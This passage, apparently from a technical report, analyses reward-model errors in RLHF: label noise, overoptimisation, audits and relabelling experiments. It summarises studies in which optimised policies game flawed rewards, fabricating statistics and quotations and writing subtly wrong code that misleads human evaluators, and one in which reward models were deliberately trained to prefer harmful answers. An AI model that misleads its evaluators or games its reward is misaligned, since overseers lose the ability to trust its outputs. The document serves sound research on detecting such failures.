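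In the loop just described, the reward model's errors affect later labels. Wrong labels can also directly cause generalisation error on inputs that nobody labelled. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested this on two strong public reward models with 8 billion parameters each, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. They trained each model further on 1,000 pairs of answers to either medical or financial questions. In each pair, one answer was sound and the other was plausible but harmful, and the harmful one was always labelled as better.

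They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight domains, including law, careers, sport and home safety. A different language model wrote these pairs, so that the reward models could not succeed by recognising the first language model's style. Before the extra training, neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any pair. After training on medical questions, the Llama model preferred it in 86.0% of pairs from the seven domains outside its training. After training on financial questions, the figure was 97.3%. The effect was weakest for relationship advice after medical training, at 55%.

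Any narrow training might have disrupted the model, so Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The control preferred harmful answers in only 9.5% of all pairs, but the average lead of sound answers over harmful ones fell from 37 points to 3. In the models trained on harmful labels, harmful answers led by about 3 or 4 points on average. Narrow training of either kind seems to bring the scores of sound and harmful answers close together, so that harmful labels need only a small further shift to reverse their order. Ten steps into the 63-step medical run, the scores had already moved together, but the model still preferred the sound answer in 92% of pairs.

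The reward models still worked after this training. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the Llama version lost 4.8 points after financial training and 5.3 after medical training. The models also did not prefer harmful answers on every kind of question. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, they preferred the harmful answer in 37% of pairs after financial training and 17% after medical training.

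In the medical version, the wrong preferences on medical questions are label error. If the same labellers would have judged legal questions correctly, the wrong preferences on legal questions are generalisation error, because r̂ differs from h there. The medical labels caused both errors. A developer could reduce the error on legal questions by collecting legal labels, but correcting the medical labels would remove the cause.

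Real labellers are unlikely to reverse every pair in a domain, so the experiment is closer to deliberate sabotage than to ordinary mistakes. Most of the results come from single runs, and both reward models are from the same developer. The control was not entirely harmless, since its politer answers also tended to be vaguer, and full fine-tuning raised its preference for harm to about 19%. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy against the altered reward models, so it remains untested how much of the reversed preference a policy would learn.

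## What happens in experiments that change only the label noise?

An experimenter can train two reward models on the same pairs of outputs, one with the original labels and one with a share of them flipped at random, and optimise a policy against each. Any difference between the policies should then come from the flips. Flipping fewer than half of the labels doesn't change the order of the label rewards, and best-of-n sampling depends only on order. So if the flips make best-of-n return worse outputs, they must have pushed r̂ away from h on some of those outputs, as generalisation error does.

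In two experiments from 2023, flipping some of the labels made overoptimisation much easier to see. In one of them, overoptimisation disappeared when no labels were flipped. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who observed overoptimisation with noise-free labels.

### AlpacaFarm: people, a noisy pool and one consistent annotator

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used language models as cheap stand-ins for human annotators. Their policy, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, wrote two answers to each of 10,000 instructions. Three kinds of annotator labelled the pairs:

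- crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from three OpenAI models with varied prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped
- a single GPT-4 prompt, which nearly always repeated its own choices

The team trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimised against it using best-of-n, PPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm) and fine-tuning of the policy on best-of-n outputs. They then measured the win rate, the share of a policy's answers that annotators preferred to those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the reward model's score climbed. With the GPT-4 labels it did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO. But PPO did better than best-of-1,024 when people supplied the labels and judged the results.

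Dubois and colleagues measured consistency by checking how often a single annotation differed from the majority vote of three others. This variance was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy pool and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. The GPT-4 prompt was more consistent than people but no closer to their views than a typical person. It agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, and a single crowdworker did so 66% of the time.

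The three set-ups also differ in who judged the policies. People judged those trained on human labels, the GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on its own labels, and the simulated pool, without flips, judged the rest. An ablation with best-of-n isolates the flips better:

| Training labels | Variance | Simulated win rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | Keeps rising |
| One GPT-4 prompt, 25% flipped | not given | Seems to turn down |
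| 13 annotators | 0.26 | Keeps rising |
| 13 annotators, 25% flipped | 0.43 | Turns down most strongly |

Flipping labels caused overoptimisation, but replacing one annotator with 13 did not. The team tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Overoptimisation grew roughly in step with the rate, and 25% was the lowest of these rates that produced it. They chose 25% for the simulator for that reason, so the noisy pool resembles the human results partly by design. The resemblance is therefore not independent evidence that people's labels behave like labels with 25% flipped.

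People then judged some of the resulting policies against Davinci003:

| Policy | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16, human labels | 51% |
| PPO, GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Training on the noisy simulated labels produced no improvement that people could detect, even though the team used the best PPO policy from that run and not an overoptimised one. Some of the shortfall may come from the weaker models in the pool rather than the flipped labels. PPO also did better with human labels than with GPT-4 labels, although the human labels were far less consistent. The gap is only about two standard errors, but it makes sense because crowdworkers also judged the policies. Their labels reflected the taste used in that evaluation, if noisily, whereas GPT-4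  's labels precisely measured a somewhat different taste.

### Clean and flipped labels in one pipeline

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the same gold reward model as the source of truth throughout. It had 7 billion parameters, and the AlpacaFarm team had trained it on human preferences. They used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then either left the labels unchanged or flipped 25% of them. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion.

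The researchers ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 drafts, a KL divergence of 8.4. With flipped labels, the gold score rose and then fell. Without flips, they found overoptimisation difficult to observe within that range. These were average results, and individual reward models varied. When the researchers trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same clean labels, changing only the random seed, some overoptimised and others did not. The loss on held-out pairs did not predict which ones would.

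PPO moved the policy much further, in some runs beyond a KL divergence of 150. With flipped labels, preventing overoptimisation of a single reward model required a KL penalty of β = 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. Coste and colleagues also report that cautious ensembles always reduced overoptimisation under PPO, which implies that some overoptimisation occurred with clean labels too.

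These ensembles combined five reward models, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Both methods prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n, and also under PPO with a KL penalty of only 0.01. Averaging the five scores was less reliable, because best-of-n still overoptimised when labels were noisy. In best-of-n, all three methods raised the final gold score above a single reward model's, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

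The percentage gain from ensembles depends on how well the single model did and on where the gold score has its zero, so a gain more than twice as large with noisy labels does not show that ensembles are more than twice as useful there. If label flips halve the single model's score, the same absolute improvement doubles as a percentage. Win rates against the single models differ much less. With the disagreement penalty, best-of-n won 57.2% of comparisons in the clean arm and 58.2% in the noisy one.

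All five members of an ensemble of this kind learned from the same wrong labels, so the ensemble can only cancel errors that vary with the random seed. The members disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, so label flips seem to make each score depend more on chance details of training. But ensembles helped in both arms of the experiment, so a developer cannot infer that labels were noisy from the fact that an ensemble helped.

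### How many comparisons support how much optimisation?

More labels can offset random noise, so the safe amount of optimisation should depend on how many labels the reward model has learned from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derive that the greatest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

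In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the starting policy. The formula combines two separate limits.

K limits the gain however good the policy's information is. For any positive number t, a standard inequality for KL divergence gives

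gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The number of comparisons, M, limits how much can be learned from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels contain no information about any other response. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With p = 0.01, the average gain is at most 2.3 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000.

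Perfect labels do not change this upper bound, because it already assumes that the policy always picks the best of the responses compared. With noisy labels, the policy can only perform below the bound.

A policy can come close to the bound, as a round-robin tournament between responses shows. M comparisons are enough to match every pair among √(2M) responses, or about 775 responses when M is 300,000. Perfect labels then give a complete ranking. With noisy labels, each response's share of wins is averaged over hundreds of matches, so the response with the most wins becomes almost as good as the true best as the tournament grows.

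This guarantee is useful only for enormous datasets. Suppose a response that leads by one standard deviation wins 73% of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, the proof's upper bound on the loss from picking the wrong response is about 30,000 standard deviations, which rules out nothing. The real loss is surely far smaller, but only an experiment can measure it.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They tested the trained models on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. In the noisy condition, which covered the two smaller reward-model sizes, they drew each label at random with Bradley-Terry odds set by the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the labels.

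For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. A line in log M did about as well (99.0% and 95.4%). Those runs show that returns diminish roughly logarithmically, but they give little basis for choosing between the two forms. The largest model's results, which come from clean labels only, favour √log M more clearly.

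The law implies that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 to the budget, enough for about ten times as many drafts in best-of-n. Because nobody knows p for a real system, the law gives only the budget's rate of growth, and developers still have to find the peak by experiment. The peak may come at a lower KL with noisy labels than with clean ones.

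Within the model, a policy that exceeds this budget gains nothing from the excess but does no harm. The proof uses an ideal reward model, which gives each response its expected reward given the labels. A response that nobody has compared gets an average score, so optimisation does not push the policy towards it. A trained network may instead score an unfamiliar output above everything in its data. Noise therefore explains why gains level off early, but the gold score falls only if the network also overrates some outputs.

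### Why did clean labels fail for Gao and not in AlpacaFarm?

The experiments with consistent labels differ in several ways that could explain their different results:

| | Gao and colleagues | Dubois and colleagues, GPT-4 labels | Coste and colleagues, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training comparisons | 90,000 | 10,000 | 46,000 |
| Reward model parameters | 3 million to 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 million to 1.3 billion |
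| Most drafts in best-of-n | 60,000 | 1,024 | 12,500 |
| KL divergence at that point | 10.0 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
| Measure of success | Average gold score | Win rate, judged by GPT-4 | Average gold score |
| Overoptimisation in best-of-n | Yes | No | Hard to see on average |

AlpacaFarm may have stopped optimising too early to see overoptimisation in its GPT-4 arm. Coste and colleagues attribute their own trouble seeing overoptimisation without noise to a limited optimisation range. This explanation is plausible but untested for AlpacaFarm, because nobody has extended its GPT-4 arm beyond 1,024 drafts. AlpacaFarm also found no fall in performance under PPO with GPT-4 labels, but a longer run might have shown one.

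Larger reward models reduced overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments. AlpacaFarm's reward model was more than twice as large as their largest, which could have delayed a fall in performance. The number of comparisons cannot explain the difference, because AlpacaFarm had far fewer, which should have made overoptimisation worse.

**Evaluator.** A win rate is less sensitive to very bad answers than an average score is. Suppose heavy optimisation raises the scores of 95 answers in 100 by 0.5 each and lowers the other five by 12. The average score falls by 0.125, but the win rate probably rises. Neither paper plots both measures for the same policies, so nobody has tested this explanation either.

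GPT-4's consistency may also have hidden overoptimisation instead of preventing it. GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training pairs and judge the policies, so a flaw that biased its labels in a response's favour would also have raised the win rate. People judged only one policy trained on GPT-4's labels, after 30 steps of PPO, so we don't know whether they would have seen a decline later.

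Annotator consistency is the one explanation that the AlpacaFarm team tested directly, by adding flips to the same GPT-4 labels. The ablation shows that noise can make the fall occur within 1,024 drafts. Noise isn't necessary for failure, though, since Gao and colleagues found failures without it, as did Tien and colleagues when they trained simulated robots. The results are compatible if clean labels also lead to overoptimisation eventually and noise makes it happen sooner.

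Noise might do this simply by making the data less informative. By the arithmetic for close pairs, flipping 25% of the labels makes them a quarter as informative, so AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labels, with 25% flipped, were equivalent to about 2,500 unflipped ones. That is close to the 2,000 labels at which Gao and colleagues' reward models barely beat guessing. With 17.5% flipped, the labels were equivalent to about 4,200 unflipped ones, and with 35% flipped, to only about 900, which fits the order of the results.

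An experimenter could test this by training one reward model on 10,000 labels with 25% flipped and another on 2,500 clean ones. If the two overoptimise equally, flips do harm by wasting data. If the model trained on flipped labels overoptimises more, the network has also learned something from the flips, perhaps by memorising them. Coste and colleagues made five passes over their data, which gives a network more opportunity to memorise. They also varied the amount of data in both arms but did not make this comparison.

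Over a short range of optimisation, label noise seems only to weaken the gain. Wu used reward models trained with some labels flipped to choose among up to 64 drafts, which is a KL divergence of at most 3.2, and judged the choices with a reward model trained on the unflipped labels. The gain shrank as more labels were flipped, and at 50% choosing by score was effectively no better than choosing at random. Every reward model's own score still rose with the number of drafts, even at 50%, so a developer who watched only that score would not have noticed that the gain had shrunk.

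A further problem with experiments on human datasets is that even the "0%" arm contains label noise. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public datasets with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, and they cite estimates that 20–40% of the pairs in such datasets are already mislabelled. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 83.9% to 69.4% and then 60.6% for Skywork-Reward, a carefully curated dataset, but only from 66.5% to 65.8% and then 64.4% for the noisier HH-RLHF. The smaller drop may mean that errors in the original HH-RLHF labels had already greatly reduced accuracy. Labels from a gold reward model avoid this problem because, before any are flipped, they are all correct by that model's standard.

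### What random flips leave out

The noise in all these experiments favours no particular kind of answer. Dubois and colleagues and Coste and colleagues flipped labels regardless of content. Aouad and colleagues' noise is more realistic because it falls mostly on close pairs, but the better answer still had at least an even chance of winning each comparison. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when labellers reliably prefer the worse answer.

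Real labels vary in more structured ways, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether even one person's labels might shift systematically during the work. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would be worse if the person who wrote a prompt also judged the answers, since people may reward agreement with themselves. Mistakes can also enter after labelling. Wu says that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went unnoticed for months, and that correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

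AlpacaFarm's human arm is the only one in the three main experiments labelled directly by people, but it could not reveal systematic label error because crowdworkers also judged the results. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. After 40 steps of PPO on their labels, the average answer had grown from 278 characters to 683. When asked who made Berlin, a policy trained on those labels wrote a confident history of the city that described Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, as its mayor. If crowdworkers reward such detail without checking it, they will do so both when labelling the training pairs and when judging the policy. The 55% win rate therefore measures success by h, and the experiment did not measure r*.

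## How can fresh labels separate the two errors?

To catch the labelling mistakes that AlpacaFarm's design would miss, developers need fresh labels on the same outputs from both the original labelling process and experts who can establish which output is really better. They can use these labels to audit the existing reward model, or to retrain it and see what improves.

### The audit

An audit has four steps:

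1. Take outputs from several levels of optimisation, such as the starting policy, best-of-16 and best-of-1,024.
2. Pair each one with an output from the starting policy for the same prompt.
3. Record which of the two the reward model scores higher, and ask several ordinary labellers to choose between them under the original instructions and time limits.
4. Ask experts to label the same pairs, with all the time and tools they need.

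The second step matters because optimised outputs may share a flaw. If all of them are padded, comparing them with each other won't reveal that the reward model overrates padding.

The developers then make three comparisons, which roughly correspond to the three terms of the split. Disagreement among the ordinary labellers measures random label error. Disagreement between their majority and the experts measures systematic label error. Disagreement between the reward model and the majority measures generalisation error, although it also includes any errors that random mistakes in the training labels caused in the model.

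Here are invented results for two systems that start out alike:

| Disagreement | Starting policy | System A, best-of-1,024 | System B, best-of-1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary labels | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Labellers' majority and experts | 8% | 10% | 32% |
| Reward model and labellers' majority | 10% | 32% | 10% |
| Reward model and experts | 16% | 36% | 36% |

The last row assumes that the two kinds of error occur independently of each other across pairs. A developer who compared the reward model only with experts would get 36% for both systems. In system A, the labellers can still judge the optimised outputs, so ordinary labels on those outputs should help. In system B, ordinary labels would mostly confirm the reward model's mistakes.

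The experts need a random sample of pairs that includes those on which the reward model and the labellers agree. Sending only the pairs on which they disagree would save money, but it would hide most of the problem in system B, where the model and the labellers usually make the same mistake.

The audit counts reversed preferences but doesn't measure how far off a score is. If labellers prefer an answer 60% of the time and the reward model gives it a lead of 4, the model ranks the pair correctly but predicts 98%. This exaggeration can do a lot of damage under a KL penalty. With enough labels per pair, developers can check for it by comparing the predicted percentage with the labellers' votes.

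### Correcting for noisy labels

Repeated labels are expensive, so developers may have only one ordinary label for most pairs. Suppose the reward model departs from the labellers' long-run majority on a share e of pairs, and a single label departs from it with probability ε. The model and the label disagree when exactly one of them departs from the majority, so the observed disagreement is

d = e(1 − ε) + (1 − e)ε

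and solving for e gives

e = (d − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If d is 0.34 and ε is 0.25, the model's own error is 0.09/0.5, or 0.18. A perfect predictor of the majority would still disagree with 25% of the labels.

With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of d is √(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000), or 0.015. Dividing by 1 − 2ε doubles it to 0.03, so the model's error could plausibly be from 12% to 24%. This range doesn't include uncertainty about ε. An ε of 0.23 would give an estimate of 20%, and an ε of 0.27 would give 15%.

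To estimate ε, developers can collect two labels on some of the pairs. Two labels disagree with probability D = 2ε(1 − ε), which gives

ε = (1 − √(1 − 2D)) / 2

A disagreement rate of 37.5% therefore implies that ε is 0.25. For the remaining pairs, single labels are slightly better value. With 5,000 labels, one label on each of 5,000 pairs gives a standard error of 0.013 for e, whereas five labels on each of 1,000 pairs give 0.017. (The majority of five is still wrong about 10% of the time, and the 0.017 allows for this.)

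The correction assumes that the labellers' slips are independent of the model's errors. This is often false, because close pairs are hard for both the labellers and the model. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with a slip rate of 5% and no model errors. The other half are hard, with a slip rate of 45% and a model error rate of 36%. The averages are again 25% and 18%, but the observed disagreement is only 26.8%, so the formula gives a model error of 3.6% instead of the true 18%.

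Estimating ε from pairs of labels would also give the wrong answer here, 18% instead of 25%, because the square-root formula assumes that every pair has the same slip rate. The two mistakes partly cancel, and the estimated model error is 14%, but developers cannot count on the mistakes cancelling.

Treating the hard pairs separately removes the bias, but single labels on 500 such pairs leave a standard error of 22 percentage points, so each hard pair needs many labels. The labels must also be new, because a reward model may have memorised some of the slips in its training data, and its outputs would then match those mistaken labels.

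### The retraining test

An audit shows where the errors are but not whether better data would remove them. To test this, developers can collect several equally large sets of new labels and add each one separately to the original data. For each set, they retrain the reward model, optimise the same starting policy against it, and have experts judge the result. The table shows what an improvement suggests when only one of the sets produces it.

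| New labels | On more of the old outputs | On the optimised policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary labellers | Random label error or too little data | Generalisation error |
| From experts | Systematic label error on familiar outputs | Systematic label error on the new outputs |

More than one set of fresh labels may improve the reward model. If ordinary labels on new outputs help as much as expert labels on the same outputs, the labellers could already judge these outputs, but the original data lacked them. If expert labels on old outputs help but ordinary ones don't, the labellers were misjudging familiar outputs, and the reward model can generalise the correction to new ones. If more ordinary labels on old outputs are enough, the developers can compare relabelling the same pairs, which reduces noise without adding coverage, with labelling new pairs of the same kind.

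Sometimes only expert labels on new outputs help, as would happen with the invented court cases discussed earlier. The old outputs cited no invented cases, so expert labels on those outputs don't help the reward model learn to reject such citations, and ordinary labellers approve the new answers. The reward model may also have exaggerated the labellers' weakness, in which case the audit would show a difference between the model and the majority.

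If a company tries only expert labels on its model's latest outputs and sees an improvement, it learns little about which error caused the problem, since these labels would help with either one.

If no set of labels helps, the reward model may be unable to represent what matters, as with the scratching robot, or the problem may be in how the policy is trained.

Some of the new pairs should compare a new output with an old one. If people compare new outputs only with each other, the labels barely constrain how the new outputs rank against the old ones. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse a related trade-off for error-free labels. Choosing the preferred output from a larger pool widens the gap in quality within each pair but leaves middling outputs with few comparisons. They recommend larger pools when labels are scarce and smaller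 ones when labels are plentiful.

One version of the test needs no new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. The same gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the summaries, so label error cannot explain the lower win rate before the correction.

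Whether the reweighting produced the gain is less clear. The method also moves the KL penalty's reference point from the starting policy to the latest one. In a single-seed ablation, ordinary training reached 59.6%, moving the reference point alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without any change to the reward model. The weighting was also very mild, because the team raised the probability ratios to the power 0.001. A pair that had become e^100 times rarer still counted about nine tenths as much as before. The ablation did not test retraining the reward model without weights, so some of the remaining gain might come from switching to a newly trained model.

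### Relabelling in rounds

Developers can also repeat the cycle, collecting labels on the latest policy's outputs before each round of optimisation. Gao and colleagues predicted that k rounds would add βd log k to the gold score, where d is the square root of the total KL divergence and β measures how strongly the gold score falls as d grows. If β were 0.3 and d were 10, two rounds would add 2.1, four would add 4.2 and eight would add 6.2.

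The formula cannot hold for every k. At k = d the benefit cancels the whole loss from overoptimisation, and for larger k the formula predicts more improvement than the initial rate would give if it never slowed. Gao and colleagues expect the law to fail once each round covers too short a distance.

Even where the formula holds, relabelling does not change α, the coefficient for early improvement. If independent noise in the scores halves every gain, it will continue to do so in each round. The formula also does not cover systematic label error, because the gold model is right by definition. Labellers who reward invented citations in the first round will probably still reward them in the fourth.

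In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. In each round, AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled outputs for 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL. For most variants the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

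The best reward models were trained on the labels from all the rounds, but by the fourth round they had four times as much data as in the first. A variant trained on only the latest round's labels is more informative because it kept the amount of data constant, and it also improved greatly on the first round. Since the labels were correct and their number stayed the same, the improvement must have come from which outputs were labelled. This is good evidence that generalisation error caused much of the original failure.

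The experiment doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues' prediction. Their formula describes one policy that moves a little further in each round, whereas Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by returning to the starting policy each round. Policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. In the retraining test, developers should therefore train from the starting policy again, or they may mistake a damaged policy for a faulty reward model.

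Larger models also benefit from labels on current outputs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy. A separate reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, simulated the human choices, sampling each one with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Switching to a newer policy every 25,600 choices did much better than labelling only the starting policy's outputs, and so did updating both the policy and its reward model after every 64 choices.

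Their best method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match 200,000 on the starting policy's outputs. Not all of this tenfold saving came from using current outputs. The team also added an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, and from every 16 drafts they chose for labelling the pair on which the networks' predicted choice probabilities varied most. (The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving at a million choices, is an extrapolation.)

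Fresh labels did not prevent every collapse. With earlier versions of the continuous method, performance fell sharply after a while, even though the reward model kept receiving labels on current outputs. Asghari and colleagues fixed this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that updates the policy. They didn't change the labels or the reward model, so the failure may have had little to do with either error.

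Outputs from the current policy are not always the best ones to label. When *InCo-DPO* (2025) trained a Mistral base model with DPO, pairs written by a much stronger model gave better results than the model's own pairs. The reverse was true for two instruction-tuned models. The paper attributes the first result to the higher quality of the stronger model's answers. DPO teaches a model directly from the preferred answers, so this advantage may not carry over to training a reward model.

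### Do people judge optimised outputs less reliably?

In all of these relabelling experiments, a model both supplied the labels and judged the results. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) instead used tasks with known answers to measure how human judgements change under optimisation.

In the first task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators could read the passage but had three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in that time. In the second task, a policy wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program on their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and compared policies before and after RLHF.

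For the questions, the team used one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
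|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise. The evaluators did not put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the optimised programs.

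Each judgement in this study mixes random and systematic error. If random slips affected fewer than half of the judgements on every item, they could not alone lead evaluators to approve 65% or 70% of wrong answers. On some of those questions, most such evaluators would therefore have approved the wrong answer, which is systematic label error. The 47.9% figure for programs doesn't support the same conclusion on its own because it is below half.

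The optimised policy fabricated statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, and it argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote. When the team rewarded policies for actual correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

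The programming reward resembles the invented system B. The reward predicted an evaluator's judgement almost as well as another evaluator did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63, respectively), but both the reward and the evaluators missed errors that the full set of tests would catch.

### What the rerun found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the original paper's code and found that the policy received only a short opening extract of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. When they ran the original code, the trained policies gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

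They then reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer Llama model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Missing information therefore seems to have been the main obstacle in this setting, since none of these changes made the human labels more reliable.

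Wen and colleagues said they deliberately limited the information because real evaluators cannot check every long document either. This is true of many labelling jobs. But their paper did not mention the truncation, and a policy that cannot find the right answer can learn little beyond making its answers sound correct.

The rerun covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, truncation affected about a third of the problems, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the policy on that task.

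The human measurements still show that optimisation can produce outputs that people judge less reliably. The rerun casts doubt on how often ordinary RLHF has this effect and how large the effect is. An audit should measure label error separately at each level of optimisation, since labellers who judge the starting policy's outputs well may do worse on outputs from more optimised policies.

### When no expert can judge

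For some outputs, such as a long argument about an unsettled scientific question, even experts may be unreliable. Developers then have three partial substitutes.

On tasks with known answers, developers can have ordinary labellers judge outputs without seeing the answer, then compare their choices with it, as Wen and colleagues did. Sometimes people only need more time to produce a trustworthy answer. For the passage questions, groups of three to five people with no time limit had established the correct choices. However, labellers may make different mistakes on these tasks than on open-ended ones. Developers can also train directly on checkable answers, so these tasks often need a reward model least.

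Developers plant an error in an output, by changing one figure or breaking one step of an argument, and ask labellers to choose between the original and the altered version. The altered version is known to be worse, so nobody needs to know how good the whole output is. If labellers usually notice the error and the reward model doesn't, the model has generalised badly. If both miss it, the fault is in the labelling process.

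Labellers' success on planted errors is weaker evidence than their failure would be, because optimisation may find errors that are harder to spot. Wen and colleagues report a related result for automatic detectors that read a language model's internal activations. One detector was almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but a similar detector did little better than guessing on programs from the policy that Wen and colleagues had optimised. Labellers who catch every planted error could likewise miss the errors that a policy has learned to hide.

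Developers can randomly divide the judges into two groups and give one of them a search engine, more time or an AI-written critique. If the groups' choices differ, at least one group is making systematic mistakes. With 500 pairs per group and one label per pair, a difference of about six percentage points is twice its standard error. If the difference grows with optimisation, that would suggest the policy is exploiting something the assistance helps people notice.

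Agreement between the groups doesn't show that either is right, since both may miss a mistake that the assistance fails to reveal. An AI assistant could also miss the same errors as the reward model, especially if developers built both from the same base model. Wen and colleagues list critiques, debate, generated tests and breaking a task into parts as forms of assistance, and note that researchers had rarely tested them on misleading errors. Developers can first test an assistant on tasks with known answers and on outputs with planted errors. If it helps people judge these correctly, a difference between the groups on harder outputs is more likely to be a correction than a new bias.

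## What can accuracy tests reveal, and what do they miss?

Most developers begin with a test that is cheaper than an audit because it needs no new labels. They hold back some of the labelled pairs, train the reward model on the rest, and count how often it gives the higher score to the labeller's choice in the held-back pairs. This held-out accuracy reflects both the reward model's errors and the labellers' slips, and it cannot detect mistakes that the labellers share.

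### The ceiling

Expected accuracy is 1 minus the disagreement rate d from the previous section. With ε again the chance that a single label departs from the labellers' majority, and e the share of pairs on which the reward model does so independently, that is

1 − ε − (1 − 2ε)e

If 25% of test labels are randomly flipped, a perfect model of the label reward h scores only 75%. A score of 70% could come from a model that gets 10% of pairs wrong at that flip rate, or from a perfect model tested on labels with 30% flips. Flips also make improvements look smaller. At a 25% flip rate, halving the model's own error from 20% to 10% raises its measured accuracy only from 65% to 70%.

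Systematic label error can lead a developer who relies on held-out accuracy to choose the worse of two reward models. Suppose 75% of labellers agree on each pair of outputs, but the majority is wrong on 10% of pairs. A model that always copies the majority scores 75%, while a model that always picks the truly better output scores 70% because it disagrees with the majority on those pairs.

In practice, nobody knows the exact accuracy ceiling. If two labellers agree on a share A of pairs, the ceiling could be anywhere from A to (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. For 73% agreement, the range is 73% to 84%. The higher figure applies if all pairs are equally hard, and the lower one applies if labellers always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

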